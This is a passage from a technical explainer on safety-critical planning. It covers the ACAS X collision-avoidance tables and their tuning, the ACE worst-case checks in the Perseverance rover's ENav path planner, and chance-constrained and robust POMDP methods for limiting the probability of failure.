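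The belief state can also include the pilot's response. After a "descend" advisory, the computer compares the aircraft's vertical rate with the rate that each possible response would produce, and updates the probability of each response. In one simulated encounter described by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, the estimated probability of compliance reached 0.95 ten seconds after the pilot began complying.

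QMDP is an approximation. It accounts for current uncertainty about the state, but the costs in the table are calculated as if the exact state will be known at every later step. This can make waiting look better than it is.

The small example shows this effect if we add a "descend" advisory that mirrors the climb. If two steps remain and the ownship is equally likely to be one step above or one step below the intruder, QMDP gives an expected cost of 0.070 for waiting and 0.079 for either advisory, so the system waits. But if the instruments provide no new information before closest approach, the last decision will still be a guess, and the true expected cost of waiting is 0.229. Climbing at both steps has an expected cost of 0.145. A climb is risky if the ownship is below, but committing to one direction gives the aircraft more time to separate.

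This is an extreme case, since ACAS X updates its estimates every second. Kochenderfer and colleagues considered the approximation reasonable because a climb or descent hardly affects how accurately the aircraft measures the intruder's position. QMDP tends to fail in problems where some actions yield much more information than others. For example, a robot might need to turn its camera before moving, but QMDP would assign no value to doing so. The researchers had not yet compared QMDP with methods that plan for lasting uncertainty, but suggested doing so.

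### Costs added in flight

Some requirements depend on information that the table does not contain, such as height above the ground or how long ago an advisory began. Adding this information would make the table larger, so the computer instead adds further costs, known as online costs, to the values it looks up. It rules out an advisory by giving it an infinite cost.

In Asmar and Kochenderfer's version, an infinite cost rules out all advisories once a descending aircraft is below 900 feet and until it climbs above 1,100 feet. Engineers set this limit by hand, not through the optimisation, at the same height as the TCAS limit that prevented a resolution advisory before the Potomac collision. Another online cost rules out advisories for the first three seconds of tracking, while the estimates settle. Others discourage changing an advisory within ten seconds of issuing it, or starting a new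 one within ten seconds of ending the last.

ACAS X is therefore partly a set of written rules too, though it has far fewer than TCAS. The online costs also weaken the claim of optimality, because dynamic programming calculated the table without them. A stored cost may be based on a later reversal that an online cost will forbid.

### Two aircraft with avoidance systems

The table is computed for an intruder with no avoidance system. If the intruder has one, ACAS X coordinates with it by the same method as TCAS, because aircraft using the two systems will fly in the same airspace for years. An aircraft that selects a climb sends the other a "do not climb" message, and the receiving computer assigns climbing an infinite penalty. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft whose transponder has the lower identification number (the leader) keeps its choice, and the other (the follower)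 must reverse.

This arrangement does not find the best pair of manoeuvres, but Asmar and Kochenderfer report that an earlier attempt to optimise both aircraft together added complexity for little benefit, and that simpler schemes did better. Two additional online costs made a large difference, one of which requires the leader to respect the follower's choice if the follower issued its advisory first. In a simulated encounter without this cost, the aircraft went through a series of reversals and passed 15 feet apart vertically, compared with 340 feet when the cost was included.

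The other penalty stops the leader from reversing for ten seconds after a conflicting message if the aircraft are within 200 feet vertically. This delay gives the leader's tracker time to detect that the follower has begun to manoeuvre. In one encounter, the penalty increased the separation from 35 to 385 feet. When both pilots responded normally, it lowered the simulated risk ratio from 0.0059 to 0.0033.

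If the follower's pilot ignores the advisory, however, the leader may need to reverse quickly. In simulations where this happened, the risk ratio was 0.029 with the restriction and 0.025 without it. The designers accepted this slightly higher risk in return for a lower risk when both pilots respond, which makes sense only if most pilots comply. Pilot compliance affected the risk more than the restriction did. When the leader's pilot never responded, the risk ratio was 0.038, more than eleven times the ratio with two responsive pilots, though still lower than TCAS's in the same test.

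Coordinating turns takes more care. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for example both to the right, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way to it. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination of turns is less obvious. Katz and colleagues explain that the drone version, ACAS Xu, therefore has a separate optimised table for selecting the message to send.

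### Several intruders

Handling several intruders exactly would require at least three new variables for each additional aircraft, which would soon make the table too large to calculate. ACAS X instead looks up the costs for each intruder as if it were the only one, then combines them. Asmar and Kochenderfer use an invented example to compare two ways of combining the costs.

| | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
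|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost for intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Larger of the two | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the two intruders' costs for each action favours a climb, which is ideal for avoiding intruder 2 but risky with intruder 1. Taking the larger of the two costs for each action, then choosing the action for which this is smallest, favours a descent, which is tolerable for both. Adding can also delay the advisory, because it counts the cost of an alert once per intruder even though the pilot receives only one alert. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X uses the larger cost.

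Neither method is optimal for the encounter as a whole. If no intruder would justify an advisory alone, the combined costs will not produce one, even though the ownship may need to climb or descend earlier to pass above or below a whole group. In the version that Asmar and Kochenderfer describe, the system also ignores any intruder that would not trigger an advisory by itself, so distant aircraft don't influence the choice. When the ownship is between two threats, one above and one below, the system can issue an advisory to level off and pass between them.

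### Who sets the costs

Engineers could in principle set the penalty for an alert by deciding how many needless alerts they would accept to avoid one near mid-air collision (NMAC). Kochenderfer and colleagues doubted that people could judge this well, and suggested choosing whatever penalty produces the desired level of safety. In practice, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working for the FAA, adjusted the penalties until the system behaved acceptably.

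Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round, the team optimised a table, ran it on millions of encounters from a statistical model and on more than 100,000 encounters recorded around busy airports, and compared the results with those of TCAS. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure of safety, disruption to traffic and acceptability to pilots. Where it fell short, the team changed a cost in the optimisation or added a new one.

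The first table was optimal for the penalties set in the model, but it would have been unacceptable to airlines because it reversed advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The penalty for reversals was too low, and the model did not account for the confusion that repeated contradictory instructions would cause a crew. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter.

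The team also tried to reduce needless alerts. More than 80 per cent of recorded TCAS alerts had occurred during normal operations, and about half of all alerts came from aircraft that were keeping 500 feet apart vertically by eye. The first three tables issued fewer alerts than TCAS in total, but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight most. Raising the general penalty for an alert helped, and the team also added a penalty that grew with the change in vertical rate an advisory required. When two level aircraft approached head-on with 500 feet between them, TCAS issued an advisory and the final table did not.

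After these changes, the final table tended to issue mild advisories at first, so it strengthened them 6 per cent more often than TCAS, although the aim was to equal TCAS on every measure. The team accepted this in exchange for fewer unnecessary climbs and descents. Another team could have weighed strengthened advisories against unnecessary manoeuvres differently and produced an equally optimal table.

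## Rover paths checked against the worst case

Worst-case reasoning is impractical for avoiding an aircraft that may turn at any moment, but it is practical for Mars rovers because the rocks around them do not move. A rover can photograph the ground ahead, calculate the worst position it could end up in on each path, and reject any path where that position would be unsafe. GESTALT, the planner on the earlier rovers, did this crudely and rejected a lot of safe ground. ENav (Enhanced Autonomous Navigation), the planner on Perseverance, makes the same check with a more accurate model of the rover's wheels and suspension.

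### The cost of treating a rover as a disc

GESTALT enlarges every obstacle by the rover's radius, in effect treating the rover as a disc. If the disc were 3 metres across, the rover could pass between two rocks only if they were more than 3 metres apart. McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and operates the rovers, reported in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* that the disc hindered autonomous driving once rocks covered more than 7 per cent of the ground. At 15 per cent, the chance of finding a 100-metre path was close to zero. Curiosity had mostly driven where rocks covered 7 per cent or less of the ground, far less than in the densest parts of Jezero crater.

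The disc suited the 20 MHz processors on Spirit and Opportunity because a disc is the same from every direction, so the software did not need a separate check for each heading. Visual odometry took more than a minute per measurement on those rovers, so the software could not quickly align the heights it measured from successive positions. Merging badly aligned heights would have put steps in the map that did not exist on the ground, so GESTALT instead rated each new view for hazards and merged the ratings.

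GESTALT produces these ratings by fitting flat planes to patches of ground and measuring their slope and how far the surface departs from them. Otsu and colleagues found that on curved ground a plane fit overestimates the rover's clearance. Engineers have to compensate by penalizing roughness and steps heavily enough for the worst terrain. These penalties make GESTALT too strict on nearly flat ground, where the rovers do most of their driving.

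### Choosing the next metre

Perseverance has a second computer for image processing, which makes visual odometry fast enough to use all the time. ENav can therefore merge the heights themselves into one map. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps ENav then takes in each planning cycle.

ENav first converts a pair of stereo images into thousands of 3D points and sorts them into a grid, giving each cell the average height of its points. It then uses this height map to build a coarser map that gives each patch of ground a penalty based on how steep and rough it is and how long it would take to cross. Patches that are extremely steep, or that drivers on Earth have marked as off limits, get an infinite penalty.

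The software then generates candidate paths. The rover cannot steer while it is moving, so each path is an optional turn on the spot followed by two arcs of fixed curvature, each 3 metres long. The version that Abcouwer and colleagues tested had 14 options for the turn and 11 for each arc, giving 1,694 paths. ENav ranks them by driving time, the difficulty of the ground they cross and the estimated difficulty of getting from the end of the path to the goal.

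ENav relies on ACE to establish that a path is safe, because the earlier steps do not. It runs ACE at regular intervals along the best-ranked path, then the next best, and so on. ACE rejects a path if the worst case at any point breaks a safety limit. Otherwise, it adds a penalty that rises as the worst case gets closer to the limits. After finding an acceptable path, ENav checks some more candidates and picks the one with the best overall score among those that passed. The rover drives only the first metre of that path, then takes new images, and the process starts again.

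The ranking is necessary because ACE takes 10 to 20 milliseconds per position on the rover's processor. Checking all 1,694 paths every 25 centimetres would take more than 22,000 runs of ACE and over three minutes. Perseverance plans its next movement while it carries out the current one, and it has to stop and wait if ENav hasn't finished planning by the time the wheels stop. Abcouwer and colleagues counted a cycle as too slow if it needed more than 275 runs, or three to four seconds. *MLNav* (2022), a later paper on speeding up the search, reports a load of 377 runs and about 4.5 seconds per cycle.

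A bad ranking wastes time but does not make the rover less safe, since every path still has to pass ACE. Abcouwer and colleagues could therefore try a neural network for the ranking without relying on it for safety.

### From wheel heights to the worst case

Perseverance has three wheels on each side. The middle and rear wheels sit at the two ends of a pivoting bar called the bogie. A larger bar, the rocker, joins the bogie to the front wheel and connects to the body at a joint. When a wheel rides over a rock, both bars pivot and the body tilts less than it would on a rigid frame. Instead of working out the exact result by repeated trial and correction, ACE calculates limits on it in four steps:

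1. It draws a box on the map around each wheel, large enough to contain the wheel's footprint at any tilt or suspension angle the rover could have.
2. It finds the lowest and highest ground in each box.
3. It works out the range of suspension angles, body tilt and belly clearance that those wheel heights could produce.
4. It compares the worst value in each range with a safety limit.

The third step uses interval arithmetic, which works on ranges instead of single numbers. For instance, ACE subtracts one range from another by finding the smallest and largest possible differences: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

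The body's sideways tilt, or roll, shows how this works. Otsu and colleagues measure heights downwards, so that a larger number means a lower position. If the left and right joints are at heights z_L and z_R and are a distance d apart, then

roll = arcsin((z_R − z_L) / d).

Suppose the joints are 1.2 metres apart, and the wheel heights put the left joint in the range [0, 0.10] metres and the right joint in the range [−0.05, 0.20] metres. The right joint's height minus the left's is smallest when the right joint is as low as possible and the left as high as possible, which gives −0.05 − 0.10 = −0.15. It is largest in the opposite case, 0.20 − 0 = 0.20. Dividing by 1.2 and taking the arcsine gives a roll between about −7.2 and +9.6 degrees. The rover would pass this test with a limit of 15 degrees but fail with a limit of 8 degrees.

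ACE can ignore everything between the extremes because roll changes monotonically with the height of each joint. Lowering the right joint always increases the roll and lowering the left joint always reduces it, so the largest roll must occur at the ends of the ranges. Checking only the extremes would fail for a quantity that falls and then rises. For example, x² is 1 at x = −1 and 4 at x = 2, but its minimum is 0, at x = 0. One formula for the suspension has such a turning point, where one of the links would be vertical, but on Perseverance this is beyond the mechanical limits, so the ends of the range are still enough. For the three wheels on one side, ACE needs to consider at most eight combinations of highest and lowest positions.

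The ranges are sometimes wider than they need to be, because different steps may assume different positions for the same wheel. One limit on the bogie's angle, for example, assumes that the rear wheel is at its highest and its lowest at once. The same happens with clearance. In the example above, the body is lowest when both joints are at their lowest, 0.10 and 0.20, which lowers its centre by 15 centimetres. The largest roll, 9.6 degrees, would lower one edge of a belly pan 1 metre wide by another 8 centimetres, for a total of 23. But the largest roll requires the left joint to be at its highest, so the edge can drop by at most 19 centimetres, ignoring pitch. A rock that leaves 21 centimetres to spare on level ground would fail the check, even though the rover would clear it in every position it could take. Otsu and colleagues accept this extra caution because it keeps the calculation short.

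The safety limits cover clearance, tilt, suspension angles and "wheel drop", the difference between the lowest and highest ground that a wheel might touch. JPL's *Perseverance AutoNav Avoids a Boulder* (2023) replays data from a drive that July in which the rover steered around a rock 35 centimetres high. ENav rejected some of the 6-metre candidate paths because a wheel might drop by more than 35 centimetres, and others because they left too little clearance under the rover's belly.

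### Testing the bounds

Otsu and colleagues first tested ACE in simulations where it received a perfect map. They placed one rover on smooth humps and hollows of varying steepness, drove another over a 20-centimetre bump, and drove a third across a model of Jezero crater made from orbital data, with rocks added to cover 10 per cent of the ground. The rovers' true tilt, clearance and suspension angles stayed within ACE's bounds every time.

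The bounds were exact on flat ground and wider on rough ground. When the rover drove straight at the bump, its true roll stayed at zero because the left and right wheels reached the bump together. ACE's bounds still included some roll, which is sensible because on real ground one wheel would probably get there first. In the Jezero model, the range for tilt was usually only a few degrees wide. But at one point ACE gave an upper limit of about 10 degrees for the forward tilt, or pitch, when the true value was about 1 degree. False alarms like this typically occur when a wheel's box contains a large rock that the wheel misses.

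The next tests used real cameras. The team drove Athena, a test rover about the size of Spirit, a total of 130 metres on a slope in JPL's outdoor Mars Yard. They compared the bounds with measurements from satellite positioning and motion sensors, and this time the rover occasionally went outside the bounds. The team then added a safety margin by lowering the lowest ground and raising the highest ground in each wheel box by a few millimetres, and reran the calculation.

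| Margin on ground height | Samples within all bounds | Largest error in roll | Largest error in pitch | Largest error in clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 2.6° | 3.2° | 12 mm |
| 5 mm | 99.70% | 1.7° | 2.0° | 0 |
| 10 mm | 99.95% | 0.7° | 0.9° | 0 |
| 15 mm | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The violations were small, and most would not have mattered unless the rover was already close to a limit. But the 100 per cent in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 15-millimetre margin roughly matches the cameras' largest height error and the team tested it on the same 130 metres of driving that had revealed the errors. Successive samples also cover almost the same ground, so there are far fewer independent tests than samples. If the cameras misjudged a stone's height by 30 millimetres, the bound would fail again.

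A longer campaign used Scarecrow, a test rover with nearly the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance. Scarecrow has a third of Perseverance's mass, so it weighs about as much on Earth as Perseverance does on Mars. Over 42 days, the team set up some of the hardest conditions they expected at the landing site, including slopes of 30 degrees and rocks covering 15 per cent of the ground. By the end, Scarecrow could drive about 40 metres through such rocks without hitting its belly. Otsu and colleagues call this indirect evidence because they could not easily measure the clearance. They also could not repeat runs often enough for statistics, because each run took 20 to 30 minutes and they kept changing the software during the campaign.

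The suspension angles, which the team could measure, again went slightly outside the bounds at times. In simulations with a perfect map there were no violations, but when the team also simulated the camera errors, violations were about as frequent and as large as on the real rover. The team attributed the violations to errors in the angle sensors and in the height map. Part of the map error comes from averaging. If half the points in a grid cell lie on flat ground and half on top of a 10-centimetre stone, the map shows a height of 5 centimetres. Averaging lowers peaks and raises hollows, so the range of heights that ACE uses can be too narrow.

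ACE ran fast enough for the mission, taking 10 to 15 milliseconds on the type of processor that Perseverance uses. On the faster computer aboard Athena, it took 11 microseconds, while fitting a plane took 26 microseconds for about 100 points and 68 for about 200. ACE takes the same time on any terrain, whereas a method that uses trial and correction to work out how the rover settles on the ground takes longest on rough terrain, where the check matters most.

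### How much safe ground ACE still rejects

To measure how much caution hurts performance, Otsu and colleagues gave the same path planner three different safety checks: a version of GESTALT's, ACE, and an exact check that is too slow for a real rover. With each check, the rover had to cross 20 metres of flat ground on 80 random maps, 20 at each of four rock densities. The table shows how often it reached the goal and, in brackets, how much longer its paths were than a straight line.

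| Ground covered by rocks | GESTALT-type check | ACE | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% (33% longer) | at least 95% (almost none) | 100% (almost none) |
| 15% | 0% | at least 95% (12% longer) | 100% (almost none) |
| 20% | 0% | much lower than at 15% (33% longer) | 100% (3% longer) |

In this comparison, the exact check always found a safe path, so whenever ACE failed, it had missed one that existed. This hardly mattered at 15 per cent cover but mattered a lot at 20 per cent. Otsu and colleagues considered the result good enough for Jezero, where the rover could almost certainly drive around the few patches with 15 per cent cover or more.

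The comparison with GESTALT is less certain because the team rewrote GESTALT for the test and used only 20 maps per density. They rewrote it because the flight software was difficult to move to another computer, for technical and security reasons. Still, the difference between 0 and 95 per cent is too large to be chance, and it agrees with what McHenry and colleagues found about discs. The maps also had no slopes. *A ROS-based Simulator for Testing the Enhanced Autonomous Navigation of the Mars 2020 Rover* (Toupet, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator for testing all of ENav on more varied terrain, with wheel slip and camera images.

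### What "guaranteed" covers

Otsu and colleagues write that the bounds are "guaranteed to be conservative". Their derivation supports this if every wheel's true height lies within its range and the map does not make the ground under the rover's belly look lower than it is. This geometric result applies to the formulas, not to the code that runs on the rover. The terrain affects whether both conditions hold. In Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), Masahiro Ono, who helped develop both ENav and ACE, calls the "enormous uncertainty" of unmapped terrain the major challenge.

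Camera errors break the condition by a few millimetres or centimetres, and a margin can cover them if engineers know how large they get. Wheel slip can break it by much more, because the wheels may end up outside the boxes that ACE checked. The problem is worse because Perseverance plans while it drives. ENav has to choose the next movement from where it expects the current one to end, using images from the start of the movement before. According to McHenry and colleagues, slip is the largest source of error in these predictions.

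ENav enlarges the wheel boxes according to a model of how much the rover slips on slopes, and enlarges them further for ground farther along the path, where the rover's position is less certain. Just before the rover moves, ENav checks the chosen movement again from an updated position. Larger boxes contain more rocks, so the rover rejects more paths. The guarantee also depends on the slip model, because if the rover slides farther than the model allows, a wheel can still reach ground that ACE never examined.

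Sinking of the kind that trapped Spirit is harder to allow for. If the wheels in the roll example might sink by up to 10 centimetres on either side, the range would grow from between −7.2 and +9.6 degrees to between −12.0 and +14.5 degrees. ACE could add such an allowance everywhere, but the rover would then reject a lot of firm ground. Applying it only to soft ground would require knowing where the soft ground is.

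Even with a correct allowance for sinking, the rover could still get stuck. Its wheels can spin in sand while it is level, with plenty of clearance and its suspension well within limits. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, point out that ENav's safety assessment is geometric and does not fully capture slip or how far soil gives way. They measure slip as the difference between the movement implied by wheel rotation and the movement measured by visual odometry, divided by the distance implied by wheel rotation. If the wheels turn far enough to cover 1 metre but the rover moves 70 centimetres in the same direction, slip is 0.3, the level Perseverance reached on one dune.

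Researchers used about 500 sols and 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving data to train a neural network that estimates slip from a camera image. On a test rover, a modified version of ENav used these estimates to penalise suspect ground or mark it as impassable before ACE checked the remaining paths. The network is promising as an extra warning but far from a conservative check. On drives kept out of the training data, it found about 70 per cent of the image points labelled as hazardous. High slip was rare in the data, so the network had few examples to learn from. The test rover drove mostly on flat ground with large rocks as obstacles, which ENav can already detect from their geometry, so the trial provides little evidence about soft sand.

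ACE also takes its safety limits as given. Between September 2024 and December 2025, Perseverance climbed to the rim of Jezero crater and began exploring beyond it. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team raised the rover's tolerances for tilt and slip so that it could drive on steep, fractured slopes. With a higher tilt limit, ACE accepts paths it would previously have rejected, and its mathematics is equally valid under either limit. Engineers who know the vehicle have to judge whether it can safely tilt that far.

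### Replacing the worst case with a probability

Otsu and colleagues suggest using a probabilistic version to make ACE less conservative, which Ghosh, Otsu and Ono proposed in 2019. A probabilistic check accounts for how likely each wheel height is, as well as whether it is possible. It can accept a path whose worst case breaks a limit if that case is unlikely enough.

In the roll example, ACE would reject the position under an 8-degree limit, because the roll might reach 9.6 degrees. The roll exceeds +8 degrees only if the right joint is near its lowest point and the left near its highest. If every height in each joint's range is equally likely and the two joints vary independently, the probability of this is about 2 per cent. A planner would then accept the position if its risk limit were 5 per cent, but not if it were 1 per cent.

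In *Path Planning with Stability Uncertainty for Articulated Mobile Vehicles in Challenging Environments*, Norouzi, Valls Miro and colleagues propose a similar method for the risk of tipping over. Their planner is more cautious where the sensors have measured the terrain less well. ACE's bounds also widen on rough ground, but a fixed margin for camera errors does not depend on how well the rover has measured the ground.

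Probabilities can also describe the soil. *Predictable Mobility* (2009) treats the soil's cohesion and internal friction as uncertain and calculates how far a rover might drift off course on a slope as a result. It produces ellipses showing where the rover will probably end up, along with its likely heading and slip. ENav could in principle use such ellipses to size its wheel boxes.

The probabilities are hard to know. The 2 per cent in the example came from assuming that all heights in a range are equally likely. But each joint might only be at one end of its range or the other, for instance because the wheels will either climb a flat-topped rock or miss it. If all four combinations were equally likely, the probability of exceeding the limit would then be 25 per cent. ACE would reject the position in both cases, because the ranges are the same. A probabilistic check based on equally likely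 heights would accept it and underestimate the risk by a factor of more than ten.

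## Plans that limit the probability of failure

A check like the probabilistic version of ACE limits the risk at a single position, but a rover passes through hundreds of positions in one drive. At a risk of 0.01 per cent every 25 centimetres, the total over 100 metres could reach 4 per cent. A designer can limit the total with a chance constraint, which requires the probability of failure over the whole plan to stay below a set value. The planner then searches for the most efficient plan that satisfies the constraint.

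Human operators at NASA have applied probability limits to landings. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) describes how they decided whether to correct the course of Spirit and Opportunity before the rovers entered the Martian atmosphere. They checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, which was 91 per cent for Spirit and 96 per cent for Opportunity.

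### A limit compared with a penalty

The MDPs described so far penalise failure. The designer chooses the penalty, and the resulting probability of failure depends on the situation. Suppose a rover can take a 100-metre route with a 2 per cent risk of failure or a 130-metre route with a 0.1 per cent risk. If a failure counts as much as 2,000 metres of driving, the expected totals are 140 and 132 metres, so the planner picks the safer route. If the safer route were 300 metres long, its total would be 302 metres, and the planner would pick the riskier one. A chance constraint limits the probability of failure directly, and a limit of 1 per cent would rule out the riskier route in both cases.

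The drawback is that the planner does not penalise risk below the limit. If there were a third route of 129 metres with a 0.9 per cent risk, a planner with a 1 per cent limit would choose it over the 130-metre route, taking nine times the risk to save one metre.

A problem may also have no plan that meets the limit. A rover can then stay where it is, but an aircraft can't. In the first worked example, a level aircraft with one decision left has a 20 per cent chance of a collision even with the best advisory. No policy could meet a 1 per cent limit from there, but the system still has to choose an advisory. A penalty gives it a way to choose, which is one reason penalties suit collision avoidance.

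### Dividing the risk among the steps

Dynamic programming adds up costs one step at a time, but the probability of at least one failure is not a sum of this kind. The union bound gets around the problem. For any events A₁ to Aₙ,

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

The right side can be larger because it counts twice any case in which two events both happen. A ten-step plan therefore meets a 1 per cent limit if the risk at each step is at most 0.1 per cent.

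This bound holds whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, the true total is 0.996 per cent, so the bound is almost exact. If all ten steps always fail together, perhaps because of one badly calibrated camera, the true total is only 0.1 per cent and the plan is ten times more cautious than it needs to be. Related failures made Knight and Leveson's programs less reliable than calculated, because their system failed only when several versions failed at once. Here a single failure ends the mission, so related failures cannot push the total above the sum.

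The limit can be split unevenly. Suppose nine stretches of a drive cross open ground with a risk of 0.01 per cent each, and on the tenth the rover can either squeeze between two rocks, with a risk of 0.5 per cent, or drive 40 metres around them. An even split allows only 0.1 per cent for the tenth stretch and forces the detour. But the risk on the open ground adds up to only 0.09 per cent, so the rover can take the gap for a total of 0.59 per cent, which is within the 1 per cent limit. Choosing the split to allow more risk where it saves the most is called risk allocation.

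A planner that replans repeatedly must also track the risk it has already taken. ENav makes a new plan after every metre. If each plan had a new 1 per cent risk limit and the rover used all of it in the next metre, the risk over 40 metres would be 33 per cent. Control engineers call this kind of replanning model predictive control and use it widely. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) reports no known version for uncertain systems that rigorously guarantees a limit on risk over the whole mission.

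### Landing and driving on Mars

Ono and colleagues developed an algorithm that automatically divides the allowed risk among the steps. It gives each unsafe state a penalty, solves the problem by dynamic programming, and adds up the risk of the resulting policy over all steps. It then raises the penalty if the total is above the limit, or lowers it if the total is lower than necessary, and solves the problem again. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the penalty. Because the same penalty applies at every step, the policy takes a risk only where it saves enough to be worthwhile. The search typically took 10 to 30 rounds, and it produces a table that even a slow onboard computer can use.

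In their first test, a vehicle crossed a 100-by-100 grid in 50 steps, with a random error in every move. When the probability of failure was limited to 10 per cent, the planned path went through a narrow gap between obstacles. With limits of 1 and 0.1 per cent it used a wider gap, and with 0.01 per cent it took a longer way round. They also simulated each policy 10,000 times on another map.

| Limit on failure | Risk calculated with the union bound | Failures in 10,000 simulated runs |
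|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.70% | 805 |
| 1% | 0.95% | 81 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 6 |

The union bound added little conservatism in the first two cases. The last row is weak evidence that the policy meets the 0.1 per cent limit, because with only six failures the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.13 per cent. The mathematical derivation is the reason to believe that it does. The simulated errors came from the distribution that the planner assumed, so the test is no evidence that real errors follow that distribution.

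The second test combined a Mars landing with the drive that follows it. *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, by Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, had treated landing and driving as a series of four decisions for a rover that NASA was considering for 2018. Ono and colleagues used a similar model, in which the spacecraft can shift its expected landing point by up to 3 kilometres on entry, 20 metres during powered descent and 6 metres at the end to avoid rocks. After each correction it still drifts, by up to about 500, 10 and 2 metres respectively. The later stages can't correct most of a 500-metre error, so the first decision has to find an area where the spacecraft can avoid hazards from almost any point it might reach.

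Orbital data for a real site, East Margaritifer, provided a map of 2 by 2 kilometres at a resolution of 1 metre, which gives four million states at each stage. Nine points on the map were science targets, and the aim was to minimise the distance the rover had to drive to visit a certain number of them.

| Limit on failure | Aim point | Expected drive | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | near target D | 637.8 m | 0.990% |
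| 0.1% | near target E | 644.8 m | 0.016% |
| 0.01% | near target E | 645.5 m | 0.0094% |

With the 0.1 per cent limit, the calculated risk is much lower than necessary. As the penalty rises, the best aim point jumps from D to E and the risk drops suddenly, so no penalty gives a risk close to 0.1 per cent. The algorithm chooses E, which keeps the risk below the limit.

The first row is an example of free risk. With a 1 per cent limit, the planner accepted 60 times as much risk as it would have near E, to save 7 metres of driving. It arrived at a penalty of about 725 metres, as if losing the rover were no worse than a detour of that length. A mission manager would probably reject that trade, but would discover it only by trying several limits. Trying several is at least practical, since a calculation took about three minutes on average.

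The guarantee covers only hazards on the map, and people usually have to mark these hazards by hand in orbital images. It also assumes that the planner has accurate probabilities for all errors and the exact state at every step.

### When the state is uncertain

If the planner has only a belief state, finding the best policy may be impossible even in principle. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) note in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* that reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost is an undecidable problem for POMDPs, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. The difficulty comes from unlimited time, because the best action may depend on everything the system has observed so far, and that history can grow indefinitely.

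An aircraft encounter ends within a minute, so an exact solution exists, but it is infeasible to compute. If the sensors returned one of only ten possible readings each second, a 40-second encounter would have 10⁴⁰ possible histories.

Solvers therefore calculate limits on the best possible cost. They get a lower limit by assuming, as QMDP does, that the planner will have more information than it really will. The cost of any actual policy is an upper limit, since the best policy can't cost more. In the earlier example with two steps left, where the ownship was equally likely to be just above or just below the intruder, QMDP gave a cost of 0.070 and climbing at both steps cost 0.145. The best possible cost lies between these figures, whatever the instruments report in the meantime. A solver improves both limits until the gap between them is small enough or time runs out.

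The upper limit matters more for safety because it is the cost of a policy that the aircraft can follow. That cost, 0.145, includes 0.02 for the advisories, so the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is 12.5 per cent. The lower limit is useful mainly for deciding whether to keep looking for a better policy.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

These methods still require exact probabilities, but engineers have only estimates of how pilots respond. A robust POMDP replaces each uncertain probability with an interval, and the solver looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over all values in the intervals. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) applies this to aircraft collision avoidance, with a probability of between 0.70 and 0.90 that the pilot responds.

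In the first worked example, the pilot responded with probability 0.8, and the probability of a collision from a level start was 4 per cent. If such an interval replaces the 0.8, the probability of a collision ranges from 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1, for a pilot who is slow twice) to 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), so the designer can guarantee only that it is no more than 9 per cent.

Sometimes the worst case is a pilot who responds promptly rather than slowly. Suppose that one decision remains and the ownship is one step above the intruder with probability 0.6 and one step below with probability 0.4. If it is below, a pilot who responds promptly to a "climb" advisory flies into the intruder's path. The probability of a collision after that advisory is therefore highest, at 36 per cent (0.4 × 0.90), when the pilot responds with probability 0.90. Allowing for this raises the probability of being above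 at which a climb becomes worthwhile from 0.70 to about 0.73.

Solvers often assume, as Galesloot and colleagues do, that the worst value can differ from one state to another. In the example, this allows for a pilot who is slow when speed would help and quick when it would hurt. The guarantee still holds for real pilots, but it may be much more pessimistic than necessary.

Cubuktepe and colleagues make the problem manageable by considering only policies with a small, fixed amount of memory. Their method improves a policy by solving a series of simpler approximate problems, then checks it exactly against the worst probabilities in the intervals. The search can miss the best policy, but the check ensures the guarantee for the chosen policy is correct. The method works on models with hundreds of thousands of states, but ACAS X's table for climbs and descents has about 15 million.

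Galesloot and colleagues train a neural network to propose policies instead. They convert each proposal into a policy with limited memory, calculate its exact worst case, and use the probabilities that caused the worst case to train the network further. This calculation guarantees how well each policy performs at worst, although they cannot prove that each round of training improves the policy. On four benchmark problems, their method was competitive with Cubuktepe and colleagues' method and sometimes better.

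Intervals don't account for events that the model leaves out. Cubuktepe and colleagues' method requires any transition that is impossible for one value in the interval to be impossible for all of them. The model therefore still omits the possibility that a pilot descends after a "climb" advisory, unless the designer adds that response.

### Severe failures and places with no way out

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure, regardless of severity. Suppose that two plans each leave a rover's battery below its required charge in 1 per cent of cases, one by 1 percentage point and the other by 30. Both meet a 1 per cent limit. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, distinguishes them by averaging the outcomes over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Over the worst 5 per cent, the average shortfall is 0.2 points for the first plan and 6 points for the second.

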